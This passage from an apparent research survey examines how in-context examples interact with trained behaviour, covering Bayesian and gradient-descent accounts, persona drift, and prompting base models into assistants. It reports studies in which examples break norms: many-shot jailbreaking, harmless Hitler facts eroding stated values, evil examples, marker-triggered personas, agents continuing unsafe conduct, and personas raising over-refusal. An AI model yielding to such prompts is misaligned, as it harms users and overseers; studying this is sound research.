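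This pattern appeared in three instruct models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Most of the tests used questions about personas, but a test with rearranged sentiment labels on financial news gave similar results. For the Llama model, predictions on held-out data correlated with the real probabilities at 0.98. The held-out data consisted of other steering strengths, so this result shows that the formula interpolates well but doesn't show that it can predict a new behaviour. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and steering stopped working as predicted when the vectors were too strong.

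### A test that the strict Bayesian account fails

Since many curves fit equally well, a better test is to check for behavior that a Bayesian learner can't produce. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have reported whether the drug worked. A model could predict the result for patient 51 right away, or it could first make up results for other missing patients, add them to the prompt, and then predict patient 51. The made-up results contain no new information, so over many repetitions a Bayesian learner's average prediction must match its direct prediction.

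The formal version is called the martingale property:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁…zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁…zₙ)

Given the same n observations, any Bayesian learner that assumes the order of the data is irrelevant must make the same prediction for the next observation as for any later one.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial problems. Predictions stayed stable when the models generated short continuations but drifted in some settings when they generated long ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

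I think order effects rule out only the strict version of the Bayesian account, in which a model assumes that order doesn't matter. Order does matter in most text, and a reader who expects patterns to change over time may reasonably give more weight to recent lines. The networks that Xie and colleagues trained were sensitive to order even in the setting built to illustrate the Bayesian account. A looser version is still possible, but it makes fewer firm predictions. It also can't account for every order effect, since some of the large swings in GPT-3's accuracy after reordering were surely just error.

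### Examples as implicit training

Training normally uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on some training data, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. According to the second theory, a transformer does something equivalent while it reads the examples.

The clearest support comes from small transformers trained to solve linear regression problems given in their prompts. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), these models can learn to emulate gradient descent and other standard methods. The best possible weights for a single attention layer carry out one step of a variant of gradient descent, and in a model with several layers, each layer can perform one step.

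Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim about ordinary language models. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀. Training it on inputs xᵢ adds an update ΔW = Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ depends on the error for input i. Afterwards the layer computes

(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ · x)

If we leave out the step that makes attention weights add up to 1, the contribution of the examples to an attention head is

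Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q)

The two sums have the same form, with values in place of errors, keys in place of training inputs and the query in place of x. Dai and colleagues therefore describe in-context learning as "implicit finetuning".

The first of these substitutions is the weak point. In gradient descent, eᵢ has to reflect the difference between the layer's output and the right answer, whereas a value vᵢ is whatever the head computes from a token. Some weights would make vᵢ an error signal, but the algebra doesn't show that pretraining leads to those weights.

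Dai and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning in two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt and fine-tuned on the same examples, using each once. Of the test items that fine-tuning corrected, the prompted models also got more than 85% right on average. The prompted models got most items right anyway, which makes this result less impressive. On film reviews from SST-2, the smaller model, when prompted with examples, answered 92.7% of all items correctly and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. On some other datasets, the prompted models were more accurate on the corrected items than on all items.

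The other evidence was that prompting and fine-tuning changed the output of attention layers in similar directions. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that the method of normalising these outputs inflated the similarity. Two unrelated random changes could score 0.25, which is higher than the original averages of 0.19 and 0.23.

Deutch and colleagues corrected the measure and added a control, a network with random weights that can't learn from examples. On the corrected measure, the trained model averaged 0.086 across five datasets and the untrained one averaged 0.088. The trained model scored higher on a second measure, which compares changes in attention weights (0.22 against 0.15), but this is weak evidence that the two procedures are the same.

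They also point out that when a model processes a prompt, what happens in one layer can depend only on the layers before it. In gradient descent, the update to a layer also depends on the layers after it, because the error comes from the end of the network. When they changed gradient descent to remove this dependence on later layers, its average similarity to prompting rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

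### Whether pretrained models do what toy models can

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that this research often confuses the claim that some set of weights lets a transformer carry out gradient descent with the claim that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights. The regression experiments support the first claim, but researchers trained those networks only on the kind of problem they later used to test them.

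The weights researchers have written by hand for this purpose are also very different from those in real models. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, one well-known construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. The construction also contains the number of examples as a constant, and nothing in it explains how a model would set this constant for each new prompt.

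Another objection is that the order of examples affects a prompted model but not standard gradient descent, which averages the error over all of them. Variants of gradient descent that process one example at a time are sensitive to order, but Shen and colleagues found them less sensitive than prompting when they gave LLaMA 7B eight examples in ten different orders.

Finally, they compared the ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same examples. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed these tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. But this test is very strict. They fine-tuned for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which leads to overfitting, and even two models fine-tuned with different settings usually shared few of their top ten tokens. They also couldn't check every part of the network for a hidden training process, and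 they call the equivalence an "open hypothesis". I think it is still open, but these results leave little reason to believe it of ordinary language models.

### The rank-one identity

The equivalence that Dherin and colleagues proved in 2025 avoids most of these objections because it doesn't depend on how a model was trained. It concerns a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. Let W be the first matrix of that network. For a given query, let a be the attention layer's output without the examples, and a_C its output with them.

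With the examples, the feed-forward network starts by computing W a_C. We want a change ΔW that gives the same result when the examples are missing:

(W + ΔW)a = W a_C

This is solved by

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), because aᵀa = ‖a‖² cancels the denominator. Adding W a then gives W a_C. Everything after this step is identical, so the block's output is too. (Real blocks also pass their input around the attention layer, which requires a second, simpler correction.) ΔW is simple in structure but not necessarily small. It has rank one, meaning that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

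Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the examples change the attention output from a = (2, 0) to a_C = (1, 1). With the examples, the network computes W a_C = (3, 4). The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (0.5, 0) and (−1, 0), so the new matrix W + ΔW has the rows (1.5, 2) and (2, 1). Multiplying this matrix by the original output a also gives (3, 4).

Suppose a second query has an attention output of (0, 2) without examples. The old and new matrices both turn this into (4, 2), so the change has no effect on it. The real examples would normally affect the second query too, but reproducing that effect would take a different ΔW. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every input position and every block, and each position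 again needs its own update.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, confirmed that weight changes can replace a prompt in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights. When they removed a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars and changed the weights instead, the model produced nearly the same probabilities. But their procedure first runs the model with the full prompt to record the activations that the changed weights must reproduce, then recalculates the changes for every new token. They also point out that infinitely many other changes would work equally well.

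The identity is therefore weaker than the phrase "the prompt updates the weights" suggests. If the user deletes the examples, a_C equals a and ΔW is zero, so the update doesn't last. The identity also holds for any prompt, including random characters, and for any weights, including those of an untrained network. It shows only that we can describe a change in a matrix's input as a change in the matrix. Since it holds whether or not the model has learned anything, it isn't evidence of learning.

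Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions can be written this way. For one simplified type of attention with specially chosen weights, the steps match real training on a regression problem. In another experiment, they combined the changes for up to 100 queries into one fixed update, which also worked approximately on new queries. This is closer to learning in the usual sense, but they showed it only for a one-layer network trained on regression.

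### An experiment that could separate the theories

The two theories can overlap, because Bayes' rule describes which answer a learner should reach, and gradient descent is a procedure that reaches that answer on some problems. Linear regression is often one of those problems, which makes it a poor test for telling the theories apart. Order effects also do little to distinguish them, because they are evidence against the simplest version of both.

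A better test would use a task absent from pretraining. Suppose we train a network only on prompts in which y = x or y = −x, with a little noise, and then prompt it with many examples of y = 0.5x. A learner that chooses between the two known rules should settle on y = x, because that rule is closer, and more examples should only make it more certain. A learner that reduces its error on the examples by gradient descent should move to y = 0.5x.

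The failure on new concepts in the artificial language points towards the Bayesian account. But that language had only five concepts, and networks trained on more varied tasks may behave differently. Shen and colleagues cite studies in which the method a network uses changes with its size or the variety of its training tasks. In one, small networks behaved like gradient descent and larger ones were closer to the Bayesian optimum.

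The test is much harder to run on a large language model, because nobody can list everything in its pretraining text. Even the private messages that Kossen and colleagues used don't settle the question, because a Bayesian could reply that the models only had to find the right combination of familiar stylistic features. To rule that out, researchers would need a rule that a model can't assemble from anything it has already learned, and it isn't clear how they would recognise one.

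## Examples that contradict a model's trained norms

If post-training mainly lowers the prior probability of an unwanted behaviour, as Arora and colleagues concluded, enough examples of that behaviour should bring it back. Most experiments concern personality and stated values, and only a few measure refusals. In several experiments, a model's usual answers changed after a handful of examples. Two other studies seem to show trained behaviour persisting despite the prompt, but neither tests examples that directly contradict a norm.

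### A trained quirk that any context weakens

Tülu 3 is an open assistant built on Llama 3.1, and its developers released all of its training data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 training prompts ask about an invention that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answers reject the claim. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that Tülu 3 also rejects true claims in similar questions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answers that he didn't. This behavior is an unintended result of post-training, so it is more a quirk than a norm.

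Murray and colleagues then added examples before the test question, as earlier turns of the conversation. These were either more rebuttals, correct answers about true inventions, or unrelated exchanges. Rebuttals raised the rate of false denials and correct answers lowered it, as expected. But every prompt with added context produced a much lower rate than the bare question did, and the rate was lower after ten rebuttals than after a single correct answer.

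Even unrelated text weakened a trained behaviour, which suggests that examples can affect what training has fixed. Murray and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3 learned its response to a short, standalone question, and that any added context moves the prompt away from that format. The ten rebuttals also agreed with the quirk, so they did not contradict a trained norm.

Another of their cases makes this plausible. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A behaviour that depends so much on wording can disappear without any example contradicting it. Models presumably learn refusals from far more varied training data than 250 questions about inventors, so refusals should be less fragile, though this experiment doesn't test that.

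The result also fits poorly with the Bayesian account, in which every rebuttal should make the next one more likely. Its formula has no term for the change in format that comes with the first example.

### Characters that fade in long conversations

Long conversations provide better evidence that a trained default persists. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 4 to 49 billion weights and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system message, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, told each model to play one of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat. The conversations ran for more than 100 rounds. In half, the user interviewed the character, and in the other half the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten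 points, from no history to the full length, and asked the same test questions after each cut.

On a personality questionnaire, the answers moved away from the assigned character's profile and towards the answers the same model gave with no character assigned. The number of word patterns that distinguished in-character answers from default ones fell by 41%. None of the conversations came close to filling a model's context window, so the instruction assigning the character was still in the context.

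At the start of a conversation, models playing a character complied with harmful requests more often than the same models did without a character, but this gap narrowed as the conversation went on. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, playing Lestat, at first stayed in character and answered a question about hurting someone, but refused it after 102 rounds. The interviews also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

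An instruction to play a character can weaken a trained norm, but the norm can recover on its own. Luz de Araujo and colleagues think the growing conversation weakens the instruction's effect until the model returns to its stronger defaults.

The characters came from an instruction rather than examples, so the study is limited evidence about few-shot prompting. But the conversation history also contained the model's earlier answers, many of them in character, and these should have worked as examples of the persona. Perhaps they did, since the characters' style and consistency held up better in the interviews than in the task conversations. Some task answers, such as a shortbread recipe, read much the same whoever gives them, so a long run of them may act as examples of the default assistant. That can't be the whole explanation, because answers about the character's background got worse at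 about the same rate in both settings. Larger models stayed in character better but still lost some of the persona.

Other conversations pull a model away from its default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 with 70 billion weights drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of chatting with itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks such drift using a direction in a model's activations that measures how close it is to its default assistant persona. Across 15,000 user messages, requests for well-defined tasks, technical explanations and how-to guides kept models near the default. Requests to reflect on their own workings or write in a particular voice moved them away, as did emotional disclosures. A long conversation can therefore restore or erode a trained persona, depending on what the turns contain.

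### Questionnaire answers that flip

Bigelow and colleagues tested examples that conflict with post-training, using five persona domains: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each domain has 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona's answer is "Yes" to half of them and "No" to the other half, so a model that always gives the same answer matches the persona only half the time. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, formatted as turns in a chat.

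With few examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the persona's answer a low probability. As examples accumulated, the probability changed slowly, then rose steeply, then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues fitted this curve with the discounted formula from the previous section, adding the steering term a·m to the prior log-odds b:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

In the earlier illustration, with a prior of 0.001, a likelihood ratio of four and α = 0.5, the alternative became more likely than the usual behaviour at about 25 examples. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds of the alternative reduces this number to about 13, and one that subtracts 2 raises it to about 41.

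The correlation between predicted and measured crossings was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 7B. The steering vectors had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct, a small model.

The experiment shows that some trained dispositions give way to contrary examples, but not how many do. Bigelow and colleagues chose domains in which they expected models to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, because they wanted to observe the whole curve. Their test questions also came from the same questionnaire as the examples. A model that answers "Yes" to a ruthless statement after 60 similar answers may be filling in the questionnaire as somebody else would, and the experiment didn't check whether it would also treat an ordinary request differently. They present the formula as a way of predicting many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long run of examples gets a model past its refusals. That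 is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it, because none of the five domains involves refusals.

### Harmless facts that change stated values

In a study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues did test whether the effect spreads. They filled prompts with questions and answers about the life of Adolf Hitler. Each fact, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border or a favourite kind of music, was harmless and didn't identify him by itself. They then asked for the model's name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth, to see whether it would answer as Hitler. In separate conversations they asked five open questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world and what it thought about men and women. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers' alignment with human values from 0 to 100.

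Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers after about six facts, and in nearly all of them by 15. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues fitted this curve well. The model's alignment score fell over the same range, and was between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 also identified itself as Hitler in about 90% of its answers, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

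The size of the drop depends on the questions. The post also reports a fall from about 92 to 53 for Llama on the same five questions, but doesn't make clear how many facts this refers to. On a broader set of 38 questions, the drop was smaller, from about 91 to 74, because the persona hardly affects many of them, especially those on AI and society.

These results are harder to explain as imitation than the questionnaire results, because the test questions are unlike the examples and none of the examples contains an objectionable opinion. A model that only copied surface patterns could not infer a view on gender roles from a favourite composer. Llama has to combine the facts into an identity and then draw on what pretraining text associates with that identity. However, the alignment score comes from a single automated judge and mostly reflects opinions given in character, so it doesn't show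 that Llama would also help with a dangerous request.

### Bad examples and broad misbehaviour

Researchers first observed emergent misalignment in fine-tuned models, when training on a narrow task changed a model's general behavior. In the best-known case, a model trained to write code with security holes expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Afonin and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can have the same kind of effect.

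Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared fine-tuning with prompting. They fine-tuned four models with 27 to 32 billion weights on insecure code. They also prompted the original models, either telling them in a system message to be evil or giving them eight examples of evil answers. Both the fine-tuned and the prompted models answered 2,000 randomly chosen user prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated how evil each answer was from 0 to 100.

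| Method | Average evil score | Correlation with distance from the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Told to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | 17.5 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues calculated the last column by comparing the activations for a prompt with the average activations for the fine-tuning data, using the models before fine-tuning. The negative correlation means that fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts resembling their training data. Since the other two methods showed no such trend, Li and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models hadn't simply switched to a general evil persona.

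The middle column is good evidence that a few examples can change a model's answers to a wide range of requests, though less than fine-tuning did. But the examples were not narrow, because they answered eight open questions, like the one about ruling the world. Openly malicious answers to such questions reveal much more about the speaker than faulty code does.

The last column is less informative about examples than it looks, because the comparison apparently uses distance from the insecure code in all three rows, although the models with eight examples never saw that code. A fairer test of how far the influence of examples reaches would measure distance from the eight questions in the prompt. Results also vary widely around the average of +0.43, from about zero for Qwen2.5-Coder to 0.77 for Olmo 3.1.

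*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found that when aligned frontier models choose actions as agents, a record of earlier unsafe conduct in the context can lead them to continue it. The record alone did not have this effect on the strongest models.

### What decides the outcome

The content of the examples matters more than their number if they don't point to a recognisable speaker. Berczi and colleagues tried several other sets of examples:

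| Examples | Effect |
|---|---|
| Facts about Hitler | Llama answers as Hitler almost always by 15 facts |
| The killer robot of the 1984 film *The Terminator* | About 30% evil answers from Llama with 32 examples, and 70 to 79% from GPT-4.1 |
| Facts about Lincoln, Washington or Franklin Roosevelt | 40 to 60% of answers fit a president by 32 examples |
| Old bird names, German cities or Israeli dishes | Essentially none with up to 90 examples |

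The last row also roughly rules out prompt length as the cause of the other shifts. Fine-tuning on the same bird names does cause a shift. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

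Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples can only select a persona that pretraining text represents well. That would explain the contrast between the Hitler examples and the list of dishes. It explains the bird names less well, because the fine-tuned model clearly had a 19th-century persona to draw on. Perhaps a request for old names is a simpler explanation for 90 old names in a prompt than a speaker from another century. Fine-tuning would remove that explanation, because the training conversations don't ask for old names.

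Mixed examples change the model's behavior more slowly. When Berczi and colleagues added facts that fit an ordinary assistant, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", Llama needed more facts about Hitler before it took on his identity. But the model can also reconcile seemingly inconsistent examples by using a surface feature to sort them. In one experiment, half of the examples were facts about Hitler with a marker around them, and the other half were assistant facts without one. The model answered as Hitler nearly every time when the test question had the marker, and stayed closer to the usual assistant when it didn't. Putting the marker on the assistant facts instead reversed the pattern.

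#### How firmly training has set the tendency

Berczi and colleagues reversed the experiment to vary the strength of a trained tendency. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, saved it after each of five passes through the data, and then tried to undo the result with examples of ordinary assistant answers. After two passes, the model identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time, and the examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, those figures were 99% and 14%.

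This is what we would expect if fine-tuning shifts the prior and examples then have to overcome it. It is also the clearest evidence in this group that training can make a tendency resistant to examples, although here the tendency is an unwanted persona and the examples follow the norms. The study doesn't show that 14% is the limit for any number of examples.

In the versions saved after one and two passes, four to eight examples of normal assistant answers at first made the Hitler identity more likely. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer layout resembled the fine-tuning data and triggered the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it. The added examples strengthened the persona by moving the prompt towards the training format, whereas in Tülu 3 added context weakened the quirk by moving the prompt away from it. In both cases, the number of examples that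 contradict a tendency is not enough to predict the effect.

When Bigelow and colleagues gave a model financial news with rearranged sentiment labels, it needed substantially more examples to adopt the new labels than to adopt the personas. This is surprising because post-training is supposed to suppress those personas, whereas the meaning of "positive" comes mostly from pretraining. The two tasks differ in other ways, including the number of possible answers, so this is only a hint that a norm from post-training can be easier to shift than the ordinary meaning of a word.

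#### Which model it is

Larger models are not reliably better at resisting such examples. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 began to match the personas in Bigelow and colleagues' questionnaires after a few examples, while the 8-billion-parameter version often needed more. Similarly, in the experiments with reversed labels, larger models of one family gave more weight to the examples.

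The pattern does not hold across model families. With the facts about Hitler, Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) shifted fastest, Qwen3-Next (80 billion) was intermediate, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion) resisted most. GPT-4.1's alignment score fell much less than Llama's on those facts, but the Terminator examples affected it far more, and about 44% of its answers were evil after a single example. A model's resistance to one persona is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another. All of these models predate the current leading ones, which could be more or less resistant.

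### Whether the norm is overwritten or another speaker selected

Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so they can't erase a trained norm. They could still lead the model to break the norm in two ways. The model might keep answering as the assistant, but one that no longer follows the norm, or it might answer as a different character to whom the norm never applied.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a general version of the second idea. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how training on an answer will generalise, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a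 malicious person in general.

Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from changing the training prompts. When the user in those prompts explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes a model broadly misaligned. The code now suggests a programmer who follows instructions. The researchers mostly discuss training, but the same reasoning applies to a prompt, where each example is evidence about who is speaking.

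The results with harmless facts fit this account well. None of the examples breaks a norm, so the model has no violation to copy, yet its stated values change along with its name. The experiment with markers is stronger evidence, because one prompt produced both speakers. The assistant's usual answers were still available while the other persona was active, which is hard to explain if the examples had overwritten the norm. However, the prompt also contained facts about the assistant that kept those answers likely, so the experiment doesn't show that they would remain available without those facts.

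Fine-tuning can also make a model's behavior depend on the prompt's format. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler only when a marker was present. Examples of ordinary assistant answers with the marker lowered the rate of Hitler answers from 60% to zero, but the same kind of examples without the marker raised it to 72%. A user who tried to correct this model with examples that lacked the marker would therefore make it slightly worse.

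Simple selection doesn't easily explain how GPT-4.1 behaved without fine-tuning. It claimed to be Hitler in about 90% of its answers but kept most of its alignment score, so it took on the name without most of the values. It may have been playing a role as the Assistant, as an actor does, with the Assistant's norms still limiting the performance. Berczi and colleagues report early signs of this. Some answers treat the persona as an imitation, in the first or third person, while others show no awareness of imitating. Neither "overwritten" nor "selected" describes the answers that treat it as an imitation very well.

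Li and colleagues' findings on distance raise a different objection, which applies more to fine-tuning than to examples. If training had replaced the Assistant with a malicious character, the fine-tuned models should presumably have misbehaved everywhere, but they did so mostly near their training data. Marks and colleagues could answer that training shifts a mixture of characters, and that the prompt still influences which one the model plays. They leave open how complete their account is. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) takes an intermediate position, in which how far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads depends on how the persona evoked by the training context relates to the default one.

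In Bigelow and colleagues' questionnaires, the model could have changed its standards or taken on a persona, since both would produce the same "Yes" and "No" answers to similar statements. Following the questionnaire with requests that the persona would treat differently from the Assistant would help to distinguish the two. If only its questionnaire answers had changed, the model would still handle those requests as the Assistant normally does.

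## Examples in place of alignment training

The experiments with facts about Hitler moved assistants away from their trained norms. Other researchers have given a base model, which has no such norms, a few examples of an assistant's answers to see whether it will behave like an assistant. If it does, it must have learned most of that behaviour in pretraining, and post-training mainly selects it.

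### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training (the "alignment" in the name) teaches it which format to use with people. A base model could continue a question as a forum thread, an exam paper or a helpful reply, and post-training makes it produce the reply.

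"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this hypothesis by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Human raters compared its answers to 300 test prompts with GPT-4's and judged them equal or better in 43% of cases. That is impressive for so little data, but the raters preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57%. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, prompting a model without changing its weights is a stricter test of the hypothesis.

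### Comparing base and trained models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the exact places where post-training changes an answer:

1. The trained model writes a complete answer, always taking its most likely token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and everything the trained model has written so far.
3. The researchers record where the trained model's next token ranks in the base model's list of likely tokens.

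The chat version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) produced the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and one of its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, Lin and colleagues found that 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot", while words that carried the facts rarely changed. The base and trained models differed most at the start of an answer.

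Later work has found similar numbers. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that 78.9% of first choices were unchanged and 5.5% of tokens clearly shifted on maths and reasoning benchmarks, apparently for a model trained by imitation. But *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning may be less superficial than style.

A small share of tokens can still determine the content of an answer. At 6%, a 200-token answer contains 12 tokens that the base model would probably not have written. If one of them is the "cannot" in "I cannot help with that", it determines the rest of the answer. The method hides this effect because the base model always continues from the trained model's words and never has to produce the right opening itself.

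In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights on a set of maths problems. It solved 42%. When the researchers fixed only the first two tokens of its answers (a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay"), it solved 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reward. This supports the view that the base model already had the ability, but it also shows that a model's score can depend heavily on two tokens.

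### URIAL, a prompt that imitates an assistant

Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the missing style with a prompt, which they call URIAL. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with carefully written answers. One user asks about types of renewable energy, another how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and a third how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers open with a friendly greeting, use numbered lists where they fit, and close with a summary or an offer of more help. In the answer about torture, the assistant declines, explains why and suggests other steps. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every new question.

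For the evaluation, GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones:

| Model and method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, no examples | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Same, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Same, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
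| Same, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B base, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the prompt beat the developers' post-training. It also beat plain examples by a wide margin, which suggests that the style of the answers matters a lot. But Lin and colleagues modelled that style on ChatGPT's, and a judge from the same company may well favour it. They did check the judge's scores against human comparisons of pairs of answers, and the two agreed 87.8% of the time.

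### A test with follow-up questions

URIAL does worse on MT-Bench, an established test in which GPT-4 grades answers to a question and to a follow-up, on a scale from 1 to 10. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared nine base models using URIAL with their post-trained versions. Seven of the pairs are shown here:

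| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, post-trained | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

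URIAL scored higher than post-training on the first answer for only two of the nine models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests, and it scored lower on the follow-up for all nine. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the 70-billion-weight model's first-answer score barely changed with URIAL (7.61 to 7.71) but rose from 7.37 to 8.96 with post-training. The early parity may therefore partly reflect how weak post-training was in 2023.

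#### What the decoding settings contribute

Some of URIAL's success comes from its token-selection settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which always selects the most likely token instead of drawing one at random according to the probabilities, and a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first answer with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL.

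At a temperature of 1, with no limit on which tokens could be sampled, the base model's answers became much worse even with URIAL, while the post-trained model's scores barely changed. Post-training had apparently made bad tokens less likely. A token-by-token comparison of top choices can miss this change, because two models can have the same first choice at a position and still give different amounts of probability to bad tokens.

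#### What the examples contribute

Removing the description of a good assistant from URIAL made no clear difference to the MT-Bench scores, whereas adding examples one at a time raised the score for the first answer. Zhao and colleagues then altered the pairing of questions and answers. These are the scores for the first answer from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Examples in the prompt | Three examples | Six examples |
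|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Answers without their questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Correct pairs | 6.95 | 7.81 |

With three examples, showing only the answers gave nearly the full benefit, as expected if they mainly convey a style. But with six examples, consistently mismatching the questions and answers did great harm, unlike the random labels in the experiments by Min and colleagues. The model evidently also used the relation between question and answer, and may have learned from the mismatched examples that a reply need not address the question.

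#### More examples, or fine-tuning on the same ones

Adding random examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers, improved the first answer, but the gains stopped after about 10 to 30 examples. Searching for the best examples to add worked better. A fourth example chosen this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more raised it to 7.81, still below the post-trained version's 8.27. These gains probably overstate the general improvement, because the search picked examples by their effect on MT-Bench.

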